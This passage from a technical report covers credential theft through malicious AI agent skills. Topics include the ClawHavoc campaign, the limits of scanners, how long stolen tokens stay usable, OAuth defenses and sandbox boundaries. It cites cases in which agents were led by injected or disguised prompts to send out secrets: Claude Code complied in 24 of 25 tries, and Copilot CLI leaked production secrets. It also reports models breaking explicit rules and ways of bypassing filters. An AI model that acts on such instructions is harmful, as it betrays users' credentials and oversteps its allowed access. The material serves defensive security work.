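The 26.1% includes poor habits such as not specifying the exact version of a package that a script needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate malice from carelessness, so their figure doesn't measure the share of skills that are malicious. The first three studies in the table share several authors, which makes them less independent than they look.

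The count of 157 confirmed malicious skills is probably too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds. When they later checked 413 skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, 93% contained code that runs only under conditions the test never met. Some of that code may be harmless, but an attacker could have passed the test by delaying the attack.

A few publishers can greatly change these totals. Zhao and colleagues found that two publishers had uploaded 88% of the 627 malicious skills in their April 2026 snapshot. By mid-July, ClawHub had removed everything from those two publishers, and only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in the registry.

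### The ClawHavoc campaign

The largest known attack through skills, which the security company Koi named ClawHavoc, began in late January 2026, when OpenClaw was suddenly popular. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* reports 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. Most were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools.

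According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the attackers registered as ClawHub developers and used ClickFix, a trick in which a page persuades people to run a command themselves, supposedly to install or repair something. Here the command downloaded an infostealer. OpenSourceMalware lists the infostealer's targets as API keys for cryptocurrency exchanges, wallet keys, SSH credentials and browser passwords. The `bybit-trading` skill in Chen and colleagues' sample fetched its code from the server address that OpenSourceMalware gives for the campaign, so copies had reached the repositories that SkillsMP lists.

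Some of the skills also targeted OpenClaw itself. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* mentions skills that sent the bot's credentials to addresses the attackers controlled, and PolySwarm's *The ClawHavoc Campaign* (2026) lists the bot's configuration among the targets. An attacker may not have to copy a token, because a malicious skill can act through sessions where the agent is already logged in, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks.

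Koi audited 2,857 skills, found 341 malicious ones, and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). As researchers kept looking, the campaign's count rose. PolySwarm put it at over 900 by the end of February, and SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* gives 1,184. These figures count uploads and don't show how many people installed a skill or lost a credential.

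### What marketplace scanners catch and miss

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically. ClawHub's early system combined VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, with a language model that read the code. The system looked for known malware, secrets written into the skill, and obvious prompt injections, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) described a newer combination of VirusTotal, a static analyzer (which examines code without running it) and SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. Another large marketplace, skills.sh, shows reports from Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

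VirusTotal is the most useful of ClawHub's scanners against known malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that it flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector mainly warns about skills that take more authority than they need or don't disclose what they do. The comparison may overstate VirusTotal's advantage, because ClawHub uses VirusTotal's results when judging a skill.

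In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the scanners' results with human judgment. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing those results and marked the ones that deserved a closer look. The language-model scanner had flagged about 61% of the marked skills, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. That figure includes concerns less serious than malware, and the results apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. Still, a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill handles credentials well.

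Scanners also disagree about careless use of tokens. Gao and colleagues describe a skill for sending voice messages that tells the agent to pass an access token as a command-line argument, where other programs can see it. Snyk rated this high risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed it and flagged only a lack of user warnings. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it without flagging the credential. The five scanners compared in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) also varied widely in how many unsafe skills they caught. The project's own scanner caught about 95% of the unsafe skills in the SkillTrustBench benchmark, but its misses were concentrated among suspicious skills, insecure code and risky dependencies that had no obvious signs of malice. Most negligent leaks also lack such signs, because a script that prints a token looks much like one that prints a harmless value.

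Making scanners stricter produces many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills, but only 33 skills were flagged by all five. They then used a language model to check whether the surrounding GitHub project explained the suspicious behavior in 2,887 flagged cases, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This supports their view that most alarms are false, but the share of flagged skills that are dangerous could be higher than 0.52%. The model was given only part of each project, an attacker can write a project that makes a malicious skill look legitimate, and the check left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc campaign took place.

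A scan also covers only the files that existed when it ran. skills.sh and a smaller marketplace, SkillsDirectory, have users' command-line tools download the files from GitHub. If a developer renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that an attacker could have taken over this way, including one with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the old account names to prevent it. ClawHub avoids this problem by distributing the files itself. But a skill on any marketplace can still download harmful code when it runs, after it has passed the scan.

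## How lifetime, scope and binding decide what a stolen token can do

Scans miss some skills that steal tokens, so the damage also depends on what a stolen token lets the thief do. A token's lifetime limits how long it works, and its scope limits which actions it permits. Some tokens are also bound to a cryptographic key, so a copy is useless without that key.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief can use a stolen token. It ends when the token expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first. Revoking a token means getting the service that issued it to stop accepting it. The time to revocation includes any days or weeks before anyone notices the theft.

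Suppose a thief copies a token with lifetime *L* at a random moment in that lifetime, and the owner revokes it a time *D* after the theft. The time left before the token expires is then equally likely to be any length from zero to *L*. If *L* is at most *D*, the token always expires by the time the owner revokes it, and the thief can use it for *L*/2 on average.

If *L* is longer than *D*, the result depends on when the theft happens:

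- With probability *D*/*L*, the thief copies the token during the last *D* of its lifetime. It then expires before the owner revokes it, after *D*/2 on average.
- With probability 1 − *D*/*L*, the thief copies it earlier, and the window lasts for the whole of *D*.

The mean window is therefore (*D*/*L*)(*D*/2) + (1 − *D*/*L*)*D*, which simplifies to *D* − *D*²/(2*L*).

For example, if the owner takes 72 hours to revoke a token, the thief can use a one-hour token for half an hour on average. A 90-day token lasts 2,160 hours, so the mean window is 72 − 72²/(2 × 2,160), or about 70.8 hours. The thief can use a token without an expiry date for the full 72 hours. The table adds other lifetimes and response times, with all windows in hours.

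| Token lifetime | Owner revokes after 1 hour | Owner revokes after 72 hours | Owner revokes after 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 day | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 days | 1.0 | 56.6 | 84 |
| 90 days | 1.0 | 70.8 | 268.8 |
| No expiry | 1 | 72 | 288 |

An expiry date does little to limit a thief's access unless the token's lifetime is shorter than the time the owner needs to respond. If the owner responds within three days, a 90-day lifetime shortens that access by an average of only 1.2 hours compared with a token that never expires. But if nobody notices the theft, the 90-day token stops working an average of 45 days after it was stolen, instead of working indefinitely.

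How long a thief can use a token depends on when they get it, and that timing isn't always random. A malicious script that runs whenever the agent starts may copy a token just after the server issues it, which gives the thief nearly the token's whole lifetime. An access token found in an old transcript has usually expired.

Revoking a token doesn't always disable it immediately. Some services check an access token by verifying the issuer's signature on it, without contacting the issuer. Such a service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which is one reason to give access tokens short lifetimes.

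### A stolen refresh token

A program that copies Claude Code's credential file on Linux gets both the access token and the refresh token. The thief can then get new access tokens for as long as the refresh token works, so the formula should use the refresh token's lifetime. If that lifetime is 90 days, the mean window is again 70.8 hours, and the access token's one-hour limit does not shorten it.

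A one-hour lifetime helps only if the thief gets the access token without the refresh token. This can happen when a command prints the header of a web request, or when another program reads a token from the process list. The `google-workspace` skill that Chen and colleagues tested printed both tokens, so the short lifetime didn't protect its users.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to attack customers' Salesforce accounts. Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The attackers stole OAuth tokens for these connections, including refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's researchers, quoted in the article, found that the attacks began as early as August 8 and lasted until at least August 18.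 Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the alert didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen. Customers learned this from Google on August 26. Field Effect reports that Salesloft also revoked all Drift connections to Salesforce on August 20, about 12 days after the attackers' first known use of the tokens. A one-hour access token stolen without its refresh token would have stopped working on the first day.

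Google said the attackers didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce. The stolen tokens were valid, so Salesforce had no obvious reason to refuse them. On August 9, the attackers also used stolen tokens for Drift's email feature to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google later revoked those tokens. Wiz advised companies to replace the credentials for every app connected to Drift, because resetting only the Salesforce connection could leave other stolen tokens working.

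Drift is a hosted service, so its customers couldn't have prevented the theft by protecting their own computers. They could only have limited what the tokens allowed Drift to do. Drift's token store had the same weakness as one shared by five agents on a laptop, but it held hundreds of companies' tokens.

### Why products use long-lived credentials

An agent that answers messages at night can't ask a sleeping user to log in. A refresh token usually solves this, but if the provider cancels the login, the agent stops until someone notices. OpenClaw therefore describes API keys as usually "the most predictable option" for computers that continuously run its gateway, the process that receives messages and runs the agents.

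As Trail of Bits found with MCP servers, many outside services don't support OAuth, and a database may accept only a username and password. Even where OAuth is available, a user with several agents may prefer to paste one key into each rather than log in through a browser separately for every agent and service.

Long-lived keys are also easier to copy and store. According to OpenClaw's *Auth Credential Semantics*, OpenClaw can copy API keys and fixed tokens to a new agent, but by default it doesn't copy OAuth logins, because a refresh token may work only once. OpenClaw can also read keys and fixed tokens, which tend to last longest, from an outside secret store. It can't do this for OAuth logins, because each refresh produces a new token that OpenClaw would have to write back to the store.

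Long-lived credentials are common outside agent products too. They account for about 60% of the policy violations in the 2026 report from GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets.

### Why deleting a file doesn't revoke a token

The service that issued a token keeps its own record of which tokens are valid. Deleting a copy from a laptop doesn't change that record, so any other copy still works.

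OpenClaw users can easily overlook that deleting saved credentials doesn't revoke them. If a user removes a model provider's login while the gateway is running, OpenClaw deletes the saved credentials and stops any runs using that provider, giving "auth-revoked" as the reason. But OpenClaw warns in its documentation that removing the login "does not revoke keys at the provider". The user has to revoke them in the provider's own dashboard. Slack's command for removing a workflow app's saved tokens also leaves them valid, and Slack tells developers to invalidate them separately.

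OpenClaw's backups can preserve a key long after the user deletes it from the product. Suppose a user saved an API key when OpenClaw still kept credentials in a JSON file:

1. The user runs OpenClaw's repair command after an update. It copies the key from the old file into a database and keeps the original contents in an archive. OpenClaw's *Legacy state migration* says that these archives have `.migrated` in their names and preserve the original bytes.
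2. The user makes a full backup. It contains the agents' login profiles and, by default, any copies of the databases that OpenClaw saved before earlier migrations.
3. The user uploads backups to a storage service but doesn't set how many to keep. OpenClaw's *Backup* explains that OpenClaw then deletes none of them.
4. A year later, the user removes the key from OpenClaw. The archive on the laptop and the uploaded backups still contain it.

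The weather script could read the key from the local backup, which is an unencrypted archive even if the user has turned on encryption for uploaded copies.

OpenClaw has a good reason for keeping these copies, because without them a failed update could destroy the user's data. It avoids some of the risk by excluding credentials by default from the scheduled backups it pushes to a remote Git repository, where the history would keep them permanently. It also doesn't save old plaintext keys for a rollback when a user replaces them with references to a secret store. It advises users to treat backups, copied settings and old generated files as live secrets until they delete or isolate them. Revoking the key is simpler, and it also makes any copies in forks of a public repository useless.

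With an OAuth login, the user should withdraw the application's permission at the service, because cancelling only the current access token may leave a refresh token that can still be used to get new ones.

### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Owners often take far longer than 72 hours to revoke a leaked secret. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian's chart shows that 66% of secrets from 2023 were still valid, as were 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

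GitGuardian explains that teams can't replace a secret without risking an outage. Several programs may use an old API key, and often nobody has a complete list of them. Revoking the key stops them all, and the team may learn about one only when it fails.

These secrets were in public repositories, where some owners have probably abandoned the project or never learned of the leak. A user who discovers a malicious skill on a laptop has more reason to act quickly. GitGuardian also can't test every kind of secret, and about 46% of the critical ones have no vendor-provided test. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how long a typical agent's token stays valid after a theft, but they show that owners can't be relied on to revoke a leaked secret.

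When *D* is several years, expiry is the only limit that matters for most tokens. A 90-day lifetime would have disabled all of the 2022 secrets by the spring of 2023, whatever their owners did. When the owner responds in three days, the same lifetime shortens the exposure by only 1.2 hours.

### Narrower scopes

Even a one-hour token gives a thief with a program ready to run enough time to do serious damage. A narrow scope limits that damage. If the Git token on the example laptop can only read one project, a thief can copy the project's code but can't change it or reach the user's other repositories. If the cloud key can only restart one test server, the thief can't use it to start a hundred new ones at the user's expense.

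An OAuth application requests permissions, called scopes, when the user logs in. When it later refreshes its access token, it can request fewer scopes than the user approved, but not more. Even if an agent requests a narrow access token for each task, a thief who copies its refresh token can normally request an access token with every scope the user approved.

Users and developers often grant too much access because they can't predict what an agent will need. A missing permission interrupts the task, while an unnecessary one causes no visible problem until someone steals the token. Services may also offer only coarse choices, such as access to a whole mailbox or none.

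Read permission alone can be dangerous. A mail agent that only sorts messages doesn't need permission to send them. If its token lacks that permission, a thief who steals the token can't write to the user's contacts but can still read password-reset emails.

### Audience restriction

An access token's audience is the service that should accept it. Without an audience, a service that receives a token may be able to use it at another service that trusts the same issuer. Suppose the user connects the mail agent to a calendar service, and the calendar service turns out to be malicious:

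1. The harness asks the token server for an access token to use at the calendar service.
2. The token server includes the calendar service's address in the token and signs it.
3. The harness sends the token to the calendar service, which forwards it to the user's mail service and asks for the latest messages.
4. The mail service checks the address in the token, finds that the token is for the calendar service, and refuses the request.

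The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require a client to name the MCP server it wants a token for, and require the server to reject tokens meant for other servers. The server also must not pass the client's token on to an outside service.

Audience restriction stops a dishonest or compromised recipient from using the token at other services. It doesn't help when the weather script copies the calendar token off the laptop, because the thief can send the token to the calendar service, where it is valid.

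### Token exchange for subagents

A parent agent may have a token for all of the user's repositories and start a subagent that only has to read bug reports in one of them. If the harness gives the subagent the same token, a prompt injection in a bug report can lead to the theft of access to every repository. OAuth has a standard method, token exchange, for getting a smaller token first:

1. The harness sends the parent's token to the token server and asks for a new token that can read bug reports in one project for ten minutes.
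2. The token server checks the parent's token and decides whether its rules allow the exchange.
3. It issues a new token that identifies the user as the person who owns the access and the subagent as the program acting for them.
4. The harness gives the new token to the subagent and keeps the original.

If the subagent then leaks its token, the thief can read one project's bug reports for at most ten minutes. The hosting service can also record which subagent made each request, so the leak is easier to trace.

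The exchange protects the parent's token only if the subagent can't read that token from somewhere else. A subagent that can run shell commands under the same user account as the harness could open the file where the harness keeps it. The token server's rules determine whether the new token is narrower than the original, because the standard doesn't require it to be.

Auth0 argues that OpenClaw's main problem is the lack of any such delegation. Auth0 sells login services, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis fits the measurements of what skills can read.

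### Refresh-token rotation with reuse detection

An owner rotates an API key by hand, but a server can rotate refresh tokens automatically by issuing a new one every time an application uses the old one. OpenClaw notes that providers commonly do this. If the server also checks whether old tokens are reused, it can detect some thefts.

Suppose the mail agent has refresh token R1, and the weather script copies it:

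1. The mail agent's access token expires, so it sends R1 to the server. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It marks R1 as used and records that both refresh tokens come from the same login.
2. The thief sends R1 to the server.
3. The server finds that someone has already used R1. It can't tell whether the thief or the mail agent sent it first, so it cancels all refresh tokens from that login, including R2.
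4. The mail agent's next refresh fails, and the user has to log in again.

If the thief uses R1 before the mail agent does, the thief receives R2. When the mail agent later sends R1, the server cancels the login. An agent that runs continuously and refreshes every hour would therefore stop the thief from refreshing within about an hour, although an access token the thief already has may work a little longer. If the laptop is switched off for two weeks, the thief can keep refreshing for that long.

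Rotation with reuse detection works best against someone who copies a refresh token once and uses it elsewhere. It also makes old backups much less dangerous, because the server has already replaced the refresh tokens in them, though an API key in the same backup may still work. But a program that stays on the laptop can avoid detection by copying each new access token and letting the agent do the refreshing.

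False alarms are the main drawback. If two sessions send the same refresh token at almost the same time, or if an agent crashes before it saves R2, the server receives a used token and may cancel an honest user's login. To avoid this, some servers accept the old token again for a short period, which also gives a thief more time to use it. OpenClaw's single shared login reduces the problem. OpenClaw also leaves shared OAuth logins out of certain temporary runs, so that those runs can't refresh the same token.

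### Proof of possession with DPoP

Rotation still relies on bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an OAuth extension that requires the sender to prove it has a particular private key by creating a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The agent's harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests an access token, it sends the token server a short signed message that contains the public key.
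3. The token server puts a fingerprint of that public key in the access token.
4. For every request to a service, the harness signs a new message, called a proof. The proof contains the request's web address and method (such as "read" or "send"), the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token.
5. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the one in the token, and compares the address and method with the actual request. It also rejects proofs that are too old, and it can reject any whose unique number it has already received.

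A thief can't use a DPoP-bound token on its own, whether it comes from a transcript, a log or a printed error message. DPoP can protect refresh tokens in the same way. If the thief also captures a proof, it works only for the same address and method, and only for a short time. The proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, though, so someone who can intercept the request could still change what it asks for.

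DPoP would also interfere with Mitiga's attack, in which Claude Code sends its token to the attacker's proxy. Claude Code would sign a proof for the proxy's address, and the real service would reject that proof because it was signed for a different address. But Mitiga's attacker already had code running on the victim's computer and might have copied the private key that signs the proofs.

Binding fails if the thief can steal the private key along with the token. If the harness saves the key in a file next to the token, the weather script can copy both files and sign proofs from anywhere. To prevent this, the key has to be in hardware that signs messages without releasing the key, such as a computer's security chip. *Agent Authenticator* proposes hardware-held keys for agents for this reason. If the operating system doesn't restrict which programs can use the key, a malicious program on the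 laptop may still be able to use the chip to sign messages and act as the agent, but only while it runs on that laptop.

The outside service has to support DPoP as well. An agent can't add it to an ordinary API key, so DPoP can't protect the keys for the many services that accept only API keys.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

A hosted agent often needs a credential just to get other credentials, for example a password for a secret store. If the provider puts that password in a settings file, anyone who copies the file can open the store. Workload identity removes the stored password by having the platform confirm which program is asking. (A workload is a running program or service.) SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this, and a program called SPIRE implements it:

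1. An administrator writes a rule that gives an identity, such as `spiffe://example.org/mail-agent`, to programs that run in a particular container or under a particular system account.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to a central server that the machine is genuine.
3. The mail agent connects to the helper on its own machine and asks for its identity, without presenting a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the connection, and compares the answer with the administrator's rules.
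5. If they match, the mail agent receives a short-lived certificate and private key. SPIRE replaces these automatically before they expire.

The mail agent can now identify itself to the secret store with the certificate, so it has no permanent password in a repository or backup. A SPIFFE identity can also be a signed token, which some cloud providers exchange for their own short-lived credentials. The signed token is a bearer token, so its audience and lifetime matter as much as any other bearer token's.

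The protection is only as precise as the administrator's rules. If a rule identifies the mail agent by its user account, the weather script running under the same account also matches and can request the mail agent's identity from the helper. SPIFFE is therefore most useful in hosted services that run each agent in its own container. On a personal laptop, it would add little without stronger separation, and a consumer mail service is unlikely to accept a SPIFFE identity.

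### An attacker who stays inside the agent

None of these measures stops an attacker who controls a running agent. A malicious skill can copy each new access token as the harness receives it, or have the agent make requests that carry valid proofs. Auth0 says of the ClawHavoc campaign that encrypting files and rotating keys don't help if the compromised skill still gets the same access as every other skill.

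The owner therefore has to remove the attacker before issuing new credentials. In OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, the user first stops the gateway and restricts who can contact it, then replaces the credentials for the gateway, the computers that connect to it and outside services. For the same reason, Mitiga advises deleting the malicious command before rotating tokens.

A short lifetime can't stop an attacker from using a token that is stolen quickly, either. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Adversa had GitHub's Copilot CLI read a malicious web page, and the contents of a file of production secrets reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. A one-hour token stolen that quickly would usually lose only a small part of its remaining lifetime before the attacker's program could start using it. To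 expire first, a token would have to last only seconds, so the agent would need a new one for almost every request.

Short lifetimes still help once the attacker loses access to the agent. Suppose a malicious skill runs for 48 hours before the user uninstalls it, and it can read access tokens but not the refresh token. With one-hour tokens, the attacker's access ends half an hour after the uninstallation on average, and after an hour at most. If the skill copied an API key instead, the attacker can keep using it until someone revokes it. A user who thinks uninstalling the skill solved the problem may never revoke the key.

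Expiry also disables tokens that the user has forgotten or can't find, including copies in transcripts, error logs and old backups. A thief has little time to sell a one-hour token, and one who wants lasting access has to keep code on the victim's machine, where the user or a security program may find it.

All of this depends on the attacker not getting the refresh token, or whatever else produces new access tokens. In some designs, a separate broker holds the long-lived credential and gives the agent only short-lived tokens.

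## Limiting which files and processes an agent can reach

A script can't steal a token it can't read, whatever the token's lifetime. The weather script on the example laptop can read everything because it runs under the same account as both agents. Users and vendors can limit what it can reach in several ways, from a sentence in the agent's instructions to a separate virtual machine.

### Seven boundaries, from weakest to strongest

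| Boundary | What enforces it | Can it keep the weather script out of a token file? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | only the model's compliance | no |
| Rules on file tools | the harness | no |
| Filters on shell commands | the harness, using the command's text | rarely |
| Operating-system sandbox | the kernel | yes, if its rules deny that file |
| Separate user account | the kernel | yes, if the file belongs to another account |
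| Container | the kernel | yes, if the file is outside the container |
| Virtual machine | the hypervisor | yes, if the file is outside the machine |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every request to open a file. A hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Ranking isolation methods by strength assumes similar settings, because a virtual machine with access to the whole disk protects tokens less well than a simple sandbox that hides them.

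A user can tell the agent never to open credential files, but that instruction has no effect on the weather script, and the agent might not follow it either. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model broke an explicit rule. In 38, the model had the rule but didn't follow it, and in 28, the rule had dropped out of a long conversation. Some reports involve both.

Instructions also fail when the user gives a harmful order without knowing it. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup but asked Claude Code to send out the employee's Amazon cloud credentials. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Every try used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate.

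**Rules on file tools.** Harnesses give the model built-in tools for reading and editing files, and users can block those tools from opening certain paths. Even if a rule protects the Git token file, the agent may still be able to print it with the shell command `cat`. These rules also don't restrict the weather script, because it doesn't use the file tools.

**Filters on shell commands** check a command's text before the shell runs it. Four of the six products that Zhong and colleagues examined came with at least 75 filter rules each. But the text `python3 scripts/forecast.py "Leeds"` does not show which files the script will open, so a filter can only allow or block the whole script.

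**An operating-system sandbox** restricts the running program. The harness starts the command with limits that the shell, the Python interpreter and the script all inherit. If the script tries to open a denied file, the kernel blocks it, however the agent wrote the command. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox normally also gives each command its own `/proc`, which hides the harness's environment variables from the command.

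Running each agent under **a separate user account** uses the same file permissions that already keep Bob's programs out of Alice's files. The weather script could then read the files of the agent that loaded it, but not the other agent's. The user must set up shared access to any folder both agents need.

**Containers and virtual machines** start with their own set of files, and the user chooses which of the laptop's folders to mount (make available) inside them. Containers share the laptop's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the University of Cambridge considers a materially stronger boundary in its guidance on Docker's sandboxes.

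Programs inside a container can still reach everything placed there. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex's own sandbox is turned off while it runs in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

### How often these boundaries fail

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports covering 13 agent products. About 35 involve an actual or demonstrated leak of secrets. In 77 of the 290, the product's rules for its file tools didn't apply to shell commands. In 52, a command filter was bypassed, for example by deleting files through Python instead of the `rm` command. In another 41, the sandbox was absent, turned off or defeated. One report can count towards several of these totals.

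The reports are self-selected, and most are GitHub issues about problems that people noticed and chose to report. The counts therefore can't show how often an average session leaks a token or which product is safest. Claude Code has the most reports, 97, but the study doesn't adjust for how many people use each product. The totals are better evidence of how protections fail. For instance, the shell gap appeared often enough that file-tool rules alone are not a reliable way to protect a credential.

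### Current defaults in Claude Code and Codex

When Zhong and colleagues compared six products in March 2026, only Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in VS Code offered one as an option, and OpenCode had none.

Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October. Users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command. Shell commands can then write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and they need approval to contact a new network address. But they can read almost every file on the computer. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files and that the sandbox has "no built-in credential deny list".

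Turning on the sandbox therefore doesn't stop the weather script from reading the Git token, the cloud key or the mail agent's refresh token. It makes these credentials harder to send out, but the user has probably allowed the script to contact its forecast service. If the skill's author runs that service, the script can include them in its weather request.

To block the reads, users can list credential files and variables for the sandbox to deny, or turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so its `denyRead` rule doesn't stop Claude Code's own Read tool. A permission rule that denies Read covers that tool and, when the sandbox is on, shell commands too. Neither kind of rule restricts local MCP servers or hooks, which run with the user's full access. According to University of Vermont guidance, users can reopen a path that a managed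 sandbox rule blocks, but they can't override a managed permission rule that denies it.

Claude Code can also run a command without the sandbox. By default, it does so if a component the sandbox needs is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may propose rerunning it outside. The user normally has to approve this, but a saved approval for the same command also covers the rerun. Users can turn off both fallbacks.

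By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and limits writes to the workspace, but it restricts reads less. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example profile that denies reads everywhere except the workspace and a minimal set of system files. On the example laptop, this profile would hide all three credentials from the weather script, as long as none of them is in the project folder.

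These profiles were still in beta in July. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the default profile. MCP servers and app connectors have separate controls. On Linux and Windows, a rule that hides `.env` files may also need a search depth, and files below that depth can stay readable.

### YoloFS and the problem of undoing a read

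Fixed rules have to anticipate every file an agent will need. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that can instead ask the user about access during the session. It sits between the agent and the disk, so it checks file access by shell commands and scripts as well as by the agent's own tools.

Each folder or file can have one of five permissions:

- **Allow** permits reading and changing files.
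- **Read-only** permits reading.
- **Deny** blocks access but leaves the name visible in folder listings.
- **Hidden** makes the file appear not to exist.
- **Ask** leaves the decision to the user, and is the default.

If the weather script tries to open the mail agent's token file, YoloFS checks the rules along the file's path, starting from the top of the disk. A rule on a deeper folder replaces the rule above it, unless the upper folder is hidden. If the result is "ask", YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or save a rule for the file or a whole folder. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the rules develop as the agent works and the user can loosen or tighten them at any time.

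YoloFS keeps every write and deletion in a separate area, leaving the original files intact until the user accepts the changes. If a build script deletes an SSH key, the agent or the user can reject the deletion.

Restoring a token file after a script has read it doesn't protect the token. The script already has a copy in memory and may have sent it to another computer. The filesystem has to block the read instead.

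In the evaluation, Claude Code with YoloFS detected and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. All 11 tasks involved deleted or changed files, so they don't measure protection against token theft. On 112 simple file tasks, users would have needed to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The test program approved every request, so these results don't show whether people would make good decisions.

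YoloFS also attaches its saved rules to paths, so if the user lets Git read the folder that holds the Git token and saves that answer, the weather script can read the folder in the same session. Keeping the script out requires a separate environment for the skill.

### A design for the example laptop

A stricter arrangement would separate the two agents first and then separate each skill from the agent that loads it:

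1. The coding agent and the mail agent run in separate containers, each with its own home directory and list of processes. The mail agent's refresh token exists only in the mail agent's container.
2. The coding agent's container has one folder from the laptop, the project folder. The user's real home directory isn't mounted, so `~/.zshrc` and the cloud key in it aren't there. A rule hides any `.env` files in the project.
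3. The harness runs shell commands in a sandbox that hides its own login, settings and transcripts. It supplies the Git token only when it starts Git, and the cloud key only when it starts the cloud provider's client.
4. Each skill declares the secrets and network addresses it needs, and the user approves them during installation. The harness runs the skill's script in a process of its own, with a filtered environment that contains only those secrets. The process can open the skill's folder and an empty temporary folder. The weather skill declares no secrets and one address, its forecast service.

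The table shows what the weather script can read if the coding agent loads it.

| Data | One shared account | After steps 1 and 2 | After all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent's refresh token | yes | no | no |
| Git token and cloud key | yes | yes, if stored in the coding agent's container | no |
| Coding agent's login and transcripts | yes | yes | no |
| Project source code | yes | yes | no |
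| The skill's own files and the name of the city | yes | yes | yes |

After all four steps, the script can still read the Python interpreter and system libraries it needs to run, the replies from the forecast service, and anything the agent puts in its arguments. Normally the only argument is the city, "Leeds". But the skill's instructions still go to the model, which has the coding agent's wider access. They could tell the agent to look for something confidential in the source code and pass it to the script along with the city. Steps 2 and 3 limit what the agent can find, but it still has to be able to read the project to do its job.

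A skill that needs a secret can also misuse it. For example, a calendar skill that declares a calendar token could send that token to any address it is allowed to contact. The declaration only stops the skill from accessing the Git token.

The last two steps need support from the harness. At present the model usually runs a skill's script through the ordinary shell tool, so the harness can't easily detect that the command belongs to a skill. The harness would need a dedicated tool for running skills and would have to keep their scripts out of the ordinary shell's reach. Otherwise the agent could run the weather script with the agent's own access. Step 3 also offers less protection than it appears to, because a project's settings can make Git start other programs, which could inherit the token.

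Users can already build part of this design with the sandbox runtime, a separate program described in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. It can enclose all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers, or just a single MCP server. A user could replace the weather skill with a small weather MCP server that has its own limits. The runtime is a research preview. If its settings file doesn't exist, it starts with restrictive defaults, so it can start successfully without having loaded the user's rules. Starting a subagent in Claude Code doesn't create a new boundary, because subagents share their parent's sandbox settings.

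These boundaries don't change what the harness sends to the model, so if the agent is allowed to read a token and prints it, the token still reaches the model's provider.

### SharedRoot: a Mac's whole disk inside a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its original desktop version ran code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine contained the workspace the user had selected and a `.claude` folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

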